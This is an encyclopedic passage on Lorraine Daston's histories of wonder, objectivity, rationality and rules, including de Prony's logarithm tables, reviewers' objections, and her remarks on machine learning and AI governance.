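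Daston and Park do not think these arguments destroyed the old culture of wonder, and put more weight on a change in how educated people saw themselves. By the early eighteenth century, the elite associated a love of marvels with superstition, religious fanaticism and the common people. The elite preferred a nature that followed its laws, much as well-mannered people followed the rules of society.

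Greenblatt called the book dazzling but objected to its ending. He pointed out that elites, including scientists, never gave up wonder the way they gave up the devil. He also thought it misleading to present the essayist Michel de Montaigne mainly as a critic of curiosity, when few Europeans had been more curious. The first objection damages the closing chapter more than the rest of the book. If attitudes to wonder return like waves, as the authors say in their preface, we would expect wonder to survive among scientists.

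### How scientists pictured nature

*Objectivity* (2007) also began as an article whose account was too simple. Daston and Galison (2007) recall in *Objektivität*, the German edition, that they started work at Stanford in 1989–90. Daston had encountered the subject in the history of statistics. Galison, who was writing about physicists' instruments, came across atlases of particle tracks whose makers said they had learned from doctors. He told Pleshkov and Surman in *Objectivity and Beyond* that he went to the basement of the medical library and found thousands of atlases of everything from the wrist to the eyeball.

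A scientific atlas in this sense is a collection of pictures that teaches specialists what to look for, whether the subject is skulls, clouds or galaxies. Their makers often explained in the prefaces what made a picture good and what they had given up to get it. Some chose a blurred black-and-white photograph over an artist's sharp colour drawing. Galison and Daston used two or three thousand atlases to find out which qualities scientists valued most at different times.

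Daston and Peter Galison open *Objectivity* with the British physicist Arthur Worthington, who studied how drops splash. From 1875, he let drops of mercury or milk fall in the dark, lit each one with a flash lasting about a millisecond, and drew the image that remained on his retina. By timing the flash a few thousandths of a second later for each drop, he built up the history of a splash. In one series, mercury fell 76 millimetres onto a glass plate and shot out rays, which usually joined into 24 symmetrical arms. He also published drawings of some irregular splashes, but treated them as variations on a perfect form.

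In the spring of 1894, Arthur Worthington finally managed to photograph a splash, and it lacked the symmetry he had drawn. When he went back to his old drawings, he found that many of those had been irregular too. He had left them out because no irregularity ever occurred twice. The photographs made him see this selection as a fault, though he had previously considered it good scientific practice.

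Daston and Galison call Worthington's earlier ideal "truth-to-nature." It dominated eighteenth-century atlases, whose makers wanted to show the type behind the individual specimens. The anatomist William Cheselden traced a skeleton with a camera obscura, a device that projects an image onto a surface, and then corrected the tracing to make it more perfect. This took judgment and taste, so naturalists closely directed their artists.

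From the middle of the nineteenth century, many scientists came to see such corrections as a temptation. Under the ideal of mechanical objectivity, they tried to record particular things with as little intervention as possible. Galison gives an example in a chapter of *Objectivity in Science* (edited by Padovani, Richardson and Tsou, 2015). In the 1850s, the physiologist Otto Funke drew blood crystals as they appeared under his microscope, including yellow edges that he knew came from the lens. Funke worked by hand, and Cheselden had used an optical device, so the invention of photography alone cannot explain the ideal.

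Mechanical objectivity also made demands on scientists' character. The pathologist Rudolf Virchow said in 1877 that he had worked for thirty years to rid himself of subjectivity and had still not fully succeeded. Daston and Galison call such ideals epistemic virtues, meaning norms for seeking knowledge, which scientists adopt as part of who they are. Each responds to a particular fear. Descartes feared that nothing was certain, while nineteenth-century scientists feared that they would see their pet theories in the data.

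People sometimes ask Daston and Galison whether they mean that Newton was not objective. Galison answers that Newton cared more about universal laws and measurement, and that this does not make his work less scientific. The word "objective" also had a different meaning in the seventeenth century. Switzer (2009) notes in a review that Descartes still used "object" for a representation in the mind. The modern contrast between objective and subjective spread after the philosopher Immanuel Kant redefined the terms.

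By the early twentieth century, some scientists found that pure recording left too much unexplained. A photograph of a particle track or a star's spectrum means little to an untrained eye. The new ideal was trained judgment, in which an expert learns through long practice to recognise patterns and discount faults in the apparatus. Others, including the mathematician Henri Poincaré and the logician Gottlob Frege, gave up pictures and looked for objectivity in logical and mathematical relations that any thinking being could share. Daston and Galison call this structural objectivity.

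The later ideals joined the earlier ones without replacing them. The 1992 article *The Image of Objectivity* had presented one ideal as succeeding another. Daston told Pleshkov and Surman that she and her co-author dropped this view while writing the book, and she compared the ideals to moral virtues: an honest person can still be loyal. The book describes the process as "new stars winking into existence, not replacing old ones". Field guides still show a typical bird rather than one particular bird, because that is more useful for identification.

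Galison later saw the ideals work together in the Event Horizon Telescope, a network of radio telescopes that produced the first image of a black hole in 2019. Expert groups used their judgment to construct images, computers chose settings automatically, and the team averaged the results into a kind of ideal picture. The team argued for a year about whether the ring was objective, and tested it by removing the data from one telescope at a time and checking that the ring remained.

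### The debate over *Objectivity*

Tucker, Daston and Galison (2008) discussed the book in *Objectivity, Collective Sight, and Scientific Personae*, published in *Victorian Studies*, and the philosopher Martin Kusch reviewed it for *Isis* in *Objectivity and Historiography* (2009).

The historian Jan Golinski, writing in American Scientist (2008), admired the book but thought that pictures could tell only part of the story, because scientists also pursued objectivity through statistics, a route historians had shown to be just as important. Daston and Galison accept this limit. Daston said the project was in danger of becoming a 25-volume encyclopaedia. She also told Pleshkov and Surman that in German and French, classical scholars and historians may have argued about objectivity before natural scientists did. This is a significant concession, because it means the ideal may have originated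 partly outside the atlases.

Pickstone (2009), in *The disunities of representation*, adds that chemists and physicists learned to find new phenomena in small differences between accurate measurements and their analyses, so "virtue" could bring rewards. Scientists may therefore have left awkward details in their records partly for those rewards. This makes self-denial a less complete explanation, though it does not refute Daston and Galison.

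Daston and Galison write that history can only show what the alternatives are, not choose among them. Switzer objects that in saying this they claim for history the same detached objectivity that they have just shown to be a product of the nineteenth century. They could answer that describing several virtues fairly does not require a view from nowhere. But Switzer is right that they do not examine their own ideals as closely as Worthington's.

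Other critics assumed that anything with a history must be an illusion. Daston and Galison published their first article during the "Science Wars" of the 1990s, when scholars fought over whether science describes reality or is a social product. Daston told Pleshkov and Surman that many readers took the article to say that objectivity did not exist. She and Galison wanted to write a radical history that did not debunk its subject, and they reject the idea that scientists may choose their virtues on a whim. Even admirers have continued to read the work as debunking. In 2024, the International Balzan Foundation praised Daston for evidence that scientists' theories often rest on preconceived opinions and religious beliefs, though this is not the book's main argument.

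Some scientists thought the historians were behind the times. Surman remembered a discussion in Vienna around 2008 at which a historian cited the book and said that scientists still clung to objectivity. A theoretical biologist answered that they had stopped using it long ago. The book's last chapter partly anticipates this answer by describing nanotechnology researchers who use images to build and move tiny structures, and who care more about whether an image works as a tool than whether it is a faithful copy.

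Daston expects other scholars to contradict her books. She told Bycroft that a historian should open up a new area of inquiry, and that her goal was "not to have the last word but the first". If nobody cared enough to object, she said, the work "might as well have been written on water", though she admitted that the lack of a rebuttal might flatter her vanity.

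## What do her later books say about reason, nature and rules?

Eighteenth-century mathematicians revised the theory of probability when it conflicted with the judgment of reasonable people. By the mid-twentieth century, many American social scientists wanted rules that required no such judgment. Daston studied this change with Paul Erickson, Judy Klein, Rebecca Lemov, Thomas Sturm and Michael Gordin in *How Reason Almost Lost Its Mind* (2013), a product of one of her working groups.

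### Reason without judgment

*How Reason Almost Lost Its Mind*, which Daston wrote with five colleagues, distinguishes reason from rationality. Philosophers had traditionally taken reason to include judgment, such as the ability to see that a general principle does not fit a particular case. During the Cold War, prominent economists, political scientists, psychologists and sociologists tried to redefine rationality as following formal rules. Daston told Gross that they had one kind of rule in mind, the algorithm, which a person or machine can carry out mechanically.

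One of the book's main examples is the prisoner's dilemma, a problem from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others do. The police question two prisoners separately, and each must decide whether to confess. The table gives their sentences in years, with the first prisoner's first.

| | Second stays silent | Second confesses |
|---|---|---|
| **First stays silent** | 1, 1 | 10, 0 |
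| **First confesses** | 0, 10 | 5, 5 |

If the second prisoner stays silent, the first does better by confessing, with no years in prison instead of one. If the second confesses, the first still does better by confessing, with five years instead of ten. The same is true for the second prisoner, so two rational players both confess and get five years each, although both would have got one year by staying silent. Strategists read the same table as an arms race, with "arm" in place of "confess".

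The solution requires only the numbers in the table. Someone using ordinary judgment would also want to know who the other prisoner is and whether the two will meet again. Game theorists can account for some of this by changing the numbers or repeating the game, but somebody still has to decide which game fits the situation, and the table contains no rule for making that decision.

Daston thinks the nuclear standoff made rigid rules attractive. In *What Are Rules For?*, a May 2023 interview for *The Nation*, she told Desai-Geller that each side had to be able to predict the other's response to every move, so responses had to be automatic as well as transparent. A threat to retaliate would not deter an enemy who expected second thoughts.

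The project left Daston wondering how people had come to think of rules as rigid and mechanical, when for most of history they had expected to adapt them to the case at hand. She does not usually work on the twentieth century, and she told Desai-Geller that she kept "slipping back and back" until she ended up in the sixth century. She gave a lecture series on the subject at Princeton in 2014 and published *Rules: A Short History of What We Live By* in 2022.

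### Three meanings of "rule"

The Greek word *kanon*, which comes from the name of the giant cane plant, originally referred to a straight rod that builders used. The Latin *regula* had much the same range of meanings. Daston sorts these meanings into three groups: tools of measurement and calculation, laws and regulations, and models to imitate. The first two are still familiar, but the third has largely dropped out of use, and she wants to explain why.

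Pliny the Elder, for example, called a statue of a spear-bearer by the sculptor Polykleitos a canon, because later artists used it as a guide to the human body. They could use a different stone or give the figure curlier hair and still follow the rule. The French *Encyclopédie* still called the life of Jesus "the rule or model for Christians" in the mid-eighteenth century, according to Nicholas Heron's review in the Sydney Review of Books.

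Daston's main example is the Rule of Saint Benedict, a sixth-century guide to life in a monastery. It regulates the monks' day in fine detail but leaves much to the abbot's discretion. He is also supposed to show the monks by his own conduct what the Rule means.

She dates the decline of this meaning to around 1800. By the twentieth century, philosophers were puzzled that anyone could follow an example without a further rule explaining how. Thomas Kuhn's critics asked whether scientists could spell out a paradigm completely. Ludwig Wittgenstein asked how people follow even a mathematical rule, since each instruction for applying it would need another instruction. He eventually answered that they follow it by custom.

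### Thick and thin rules

Daston calls a rule thick if it comes with examples, exceptions and advice, and leaves room for judgment. Colin Burrow, reviewing *Rules* in the London Review of Books, gives the example of explaining a favourite pasta dish to an experienced cook, who doesn't need to be told to get out a saucepan or to chop the garlic before it goes in. A thin rule has to spell out every step for someone with no experience, and it allows no discretion.

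Thin rules rest on the assumption that all the cases they cover are alike and will stay alike. They can still be long, and a computer program may run to millions of lines. A recipe that gives a baking time of exactly forty minutes, for instance, relies on standard ovens, tins and flour. A baker with a wood fire needs to know what a finished loaf looks like. Jotwell, a site where law professors review recent scholarship, offers a rough comparison between this difference and the one between common law, which judges develop case by case, and a written code.

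Even mathematical rules used to be thicker. Ancient and medieval pupils learned algorithms through particular problems, such as dividing loaves or finding the area of a field, and compared each new problem with ones they remembered. Daston holds that the worked examples were themselves the rule, not just illustrations of it, and that historians who rewrite them as modern algebra lose part of their meaning.

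Daston first expected to tell a familiar story in which modernity replaced thick rules with thin ones, but the pandemic changed her mind. Within a week or so, planes stopped flying, ships could not dock and ordinary rules no longer applied. She now thinks that thin rules work on "islands of stability", which technology and political will can create in any period and an unforeseen event can destroy. When that happens, people go back to thick rules.

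### De Prony's logarithm tables

Her best-known case of such an island is a calculating project of the 1790s. A table of logarithms lets its user replace multiplication with addition, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors. France's revolutionary government wanted new tables to go with the metric system. The engineer Gaspard de Prony had to supply hundreds of thousands of values, far more than the country's few good mathematicians could calculate.

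De Prony had read Adam Smith's description of a pin factory, where each worker performs one small operation, and he organised the calculation the same way. A handful of mathematicians chose the formulas. A second group worked out starting values and prepared the sheets, and a much larger third group filled them in using only addition and subtraction. Daston says many in this last group had been servants in aristocratic households. According to legend, they included cooks and hairdressers whose masters had fled or been guillotined.

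The method relied on the very regular differences between neighbouring logarithms. Here is a simplified version with eight decimal places. The last two columns count units of the eighth place.

| Number | Logarithm | Increase | Change in the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 3.00000000 | | |
| 1001 | 3.00043408 | 43,408 | |
| 1002 | 3.00086772 | 43,364 | −44 |
| 1003 | 3.00130093 | 43,321 | −43 |
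| 1004 | 3.00173371 | 43,278 | −43 |

The last column hardly changes. To find the logarithm of 1005, a worker subtracts 43 from 43,278 to get 43,235, and adds that to the previous logarithm. The result, 3.00216606, is correct to eight decimal places. The worker can do this without knowing what a logarithm is, but the mathematicians have to know how long the pattern will hold, because the last column slowly drifts and small errors build up. With that knowledge, they create the stable setting in which the third group can follow a thin rule.

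People called this work mechanical although nobody used a machine. The English mathematician Charles Babbage concluded that if such unskilled people could do it, a machine could too, and he designed his Difference Engine, which he never finished, to perform the additions. Daston argues that the division of labour made algorithms mechanical, and that people could seriously think of building machines to carry them out only after that.

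Calculating machines were slow to replace human calculators. Pascal had advised users of his seventeenth-century calculator to check its results by hand, and even in the nineteenth century the Prudential insurance company kept a workshop just for repairing its calculating machines. Observatories first hired schoolboys to calculate and later hired women graduates, who were paid half a man's wage. Dorothea Klumpke, who had a doctorate in astronomy from the Sorbonne, ran the team of women calculators at the Paris Observatory.

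At the British *Nautical Almanac*, which published tables for navigators, the introduction of a punched-card machine in the 1930s at first increased the number of staff. The work remained exhausting because it demanded constant attention. Somebody also had to divide each calculation between people and machines, and Daston sees this planning as a rehearsal for computer programming. She thinks mechanization at first led people to stop regarding calculation as a sign of intelligence, rather than to see machines as intelligent.

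### Rules that failed

The later chapters of *Rules* deal with regulations and laws. For centuries, European rulers tried to control what their subjects wore, mostly to keep differences of rank visible. In medieval Venice, slaves could win their freedom by denouncing an owner whose satin sleeves were too wide. Neighbours could post anonymous accusations through a "mouth in the wall". The regulations still failed, because tailors and customers kept inventing fashions that the latest rules did not cover.

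Daston concludes that enforcing a rule is not enough, and that people also have to accept it as a norm. She adds that a determined government can keep an unpopular rule in place for a long time, and mentions the Iranian protests of 2022, which were also about clothing.

Rules meant to hold everywhere run into a similar difficulty. British officials who took regulations written for Victorian London to India soon had to adapt them to local conditions, which made them thick again. In Europe, exceptions lost favour from the seventeenth century on, and Daston treats miracles and royal prerogative as parallel cases. Many thinkers came to believe that God governed nature by laws he never suspended, and political writers increasingly regarded a ruler's power to set aside the law as arbitrary.

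### Objections to *Rules*

Jansen (2024), in *Rules and Rivals*, called the book a "multidisciplinary tour de force". The most searching criticism is Rob Lucas's essay *From Thick to Thin*, in *New Left Review*. Lucas admires Daston's learning but doubts that the book has a single subject. He argues that it groups dress codes, theories of sovereignty and mechanical calculation together mainly because the words for them share an ancient root, which does not mean that the things themselves are related.

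Daston's publication list for 2021–2024 includes a reply to critics of *Against Nature* but none to Lucas. She partly answers him in her interview with Desai-Geller, where she said that every culture has rules and that it is hard to think of a form of social control that nobody could express as a rule. This gives the category a basis other than etymology, but also makes it broad enough to cover most of social life. Lucas reports that Daston herself admits the risk of having to write the whole history of humanity.

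Lucas also objects that models never disappeared. Early computer scientists built models of the weather and the world economy, and the technology behind today's chatbots is called a large language model. Burrow has similar doubts and points out that people still speak of role models. Daston could reply that a weather model is a set of equations, not an example to imitate. That answer works less well for language models, which programmers train on examples instead of writing explicit rules.

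The two reviewers apply her terms to this technology and reach opposite conclusions. Lucas suggests that machine learning marks a move from thin rules towards thick ones, while Burrow describes ChatGPT as thin rules "aspiring to be so thick". Each has a point, since the computer carries out simple arithmetic step by step, but what it has learned comes from many particular cases. Daston's distinction conflates how a rule is executed with how someone arrives at it. The two hardly differed for de Prony's workers, but they do in machine learning.

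Lucas's last question is why states organised calculation like a factory when early capitalist firms took little interest in dividing it up. De Prony, Babbage and the *Nautical Almanac* all worked for governments or with government money. Daston does not explain this. Her example of the Prudential shows that some businesses calculated on a large scale by the mid-nineteenth century, but that was decades after de Prony, so it does not answer the question.

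### Nature, rivals and diversity

In *Against Nature*, which came out in German in 2018 and in English in 2019, Daston asks why people keep looking to nature for moral norms, even though many philosophers consider it a fallacy to infer what ought to be from what is. She argues that every norm presupposes some idea of order, and that nature offers the most visible examples. These include the specific nature that makes an acorn grow into an oak, the local balance of a landscape, and universal laws such as gravitation. Nature has so many orders that people can find one to support almost any norm, so it cannot settle their disputes. Daston still doesn't expect people to stop looking to nature, because she thinks human reason is tied to the human senses and people need to picture an order to think about it.

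*Rivals* (2023) is about how competing scientists learned to cooperate. They compete for credit and money, and their countries compete too, but no nation can observe the whole sky or the world's weather alone. For the *Carte du Ciel*, the photographic star map, observatories on several continents had to agree on a standard telescope and on who would photograph which zone. Meteorologists needed common names and pictures for clouds before they could compare their records. No authority could compel scientists to take part. Daston thinks voluntary agreement could also help peer review, in which researchers assess one another's articles before publication. In Loncar's 2022 interview, *Why Einstein Wouldn't Be Published Today*, she said that the volume of articles had overwhelmed the system, and proposed that national academies of science draw up guidelines for journals together.

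Her next book, *Diversity* (Daston, 2026), grew out of the argument about diversity that she presented in Berlin in 2023. The 144-page book, from Central European University Press, has a chapter each on the history of diversity as an aesthetic, an economic and a political value.

### Her statements on algorithms and AI

Daston has spoken about AI mainly when interviewers asked about her work on rules. In January 2020, she told Gross that two groups of people work behind the scenes of AI systems. One group divides complicated tasks into tiny steps, as de Prony did, and the other repairs the results, as moderators do when they remove offensive posts that Facebook's algorithms have missed. She made the same point in *Rules*: "Behind every thin rule is a thick rule cleaning up after it."

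She gave her fullest account of machine learning in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, in *The Exorcism of Emotion in Rational Science (and AI) with Lorraine Daston*, an episode of the podcast The Good Robot. She called machine learning flexible and powerful but "intrinsically conservative", because programmers train it on data about the past. Some American courts, for example, had tried sentencing algorithms to avoid racial bias, and the algorithms reproduced the bias in earlier decisions. But she said it may be easier to correct a known prejudice in a hiring algorithm than in a company's staff.

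Daston also called AI "our first encounter with an alien form of intelligence" and thought it a waste to make it imitate human intelligence. She said a toddler recognises giraffes after about three examples, whereas a program needs hundreds of thousands. That was a fair description of image classifiers trained from scratch, but models with broad prior training can often learn a new category from a few examples. She called the attempt to replace human workers "not only perfidious, but also doomed", and recommended using AI for predictable matters such as astronomical calculations and leaving people to deal with surprises.

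By May 2023, ChatGPT was in wide use, and her main objection had not changed. She told Desai-Geller, after warning that she was no programmer, that a more representative set of faces could correct a biased recognition system. It could not solve the deeper problem that all the examples come from the past and the future might be different. She saw no way around this. But she had told Gross that people, too, can generalise only from past experience, so her case for human judgment rests on the claim that people can improvise when experience fails them and machines cannot. She supports this claim with everyday examples, not with tests of AI systems.

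The closest she has come to proposing how to govern AI is a suggestion about software in general, which she made in the 2022 podcast. She would hand some decisions to the International Organization for Standardization, whose technical committees already agree on world standards for many products. This might stop companies from releasing programs before fixing the faults. She admitted that the idea was perhaps utopian and would solve only a small part of the problem.

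Daston has made no known statement on AI legislation or catastrophic risk from AI. Sciortino (2025) interviewed her for the *British Journal for the History of Science* in *For a history of human rationality*, and the last part of the interview concerns problems humanity faces today. His summary in Cambridge University Press's *A conversation with the historian of science Lorraine Daston* does not mention AI.

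Other writers have applied her work to AI. In December 2025, the journalist Vauhini Vara quoted *Objectivity* in an *Atlantic* article about ChatGPT and the document in which OpenAI sets out how its models should behave. According to the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science's *ChatGPT’s Self-Serving Optimism* (2025), Vara used a passage that compares objectivity to an "improvised contraption" made of mismatched parts. Daston and Galison wrote the passage in 2007 about the history of science.
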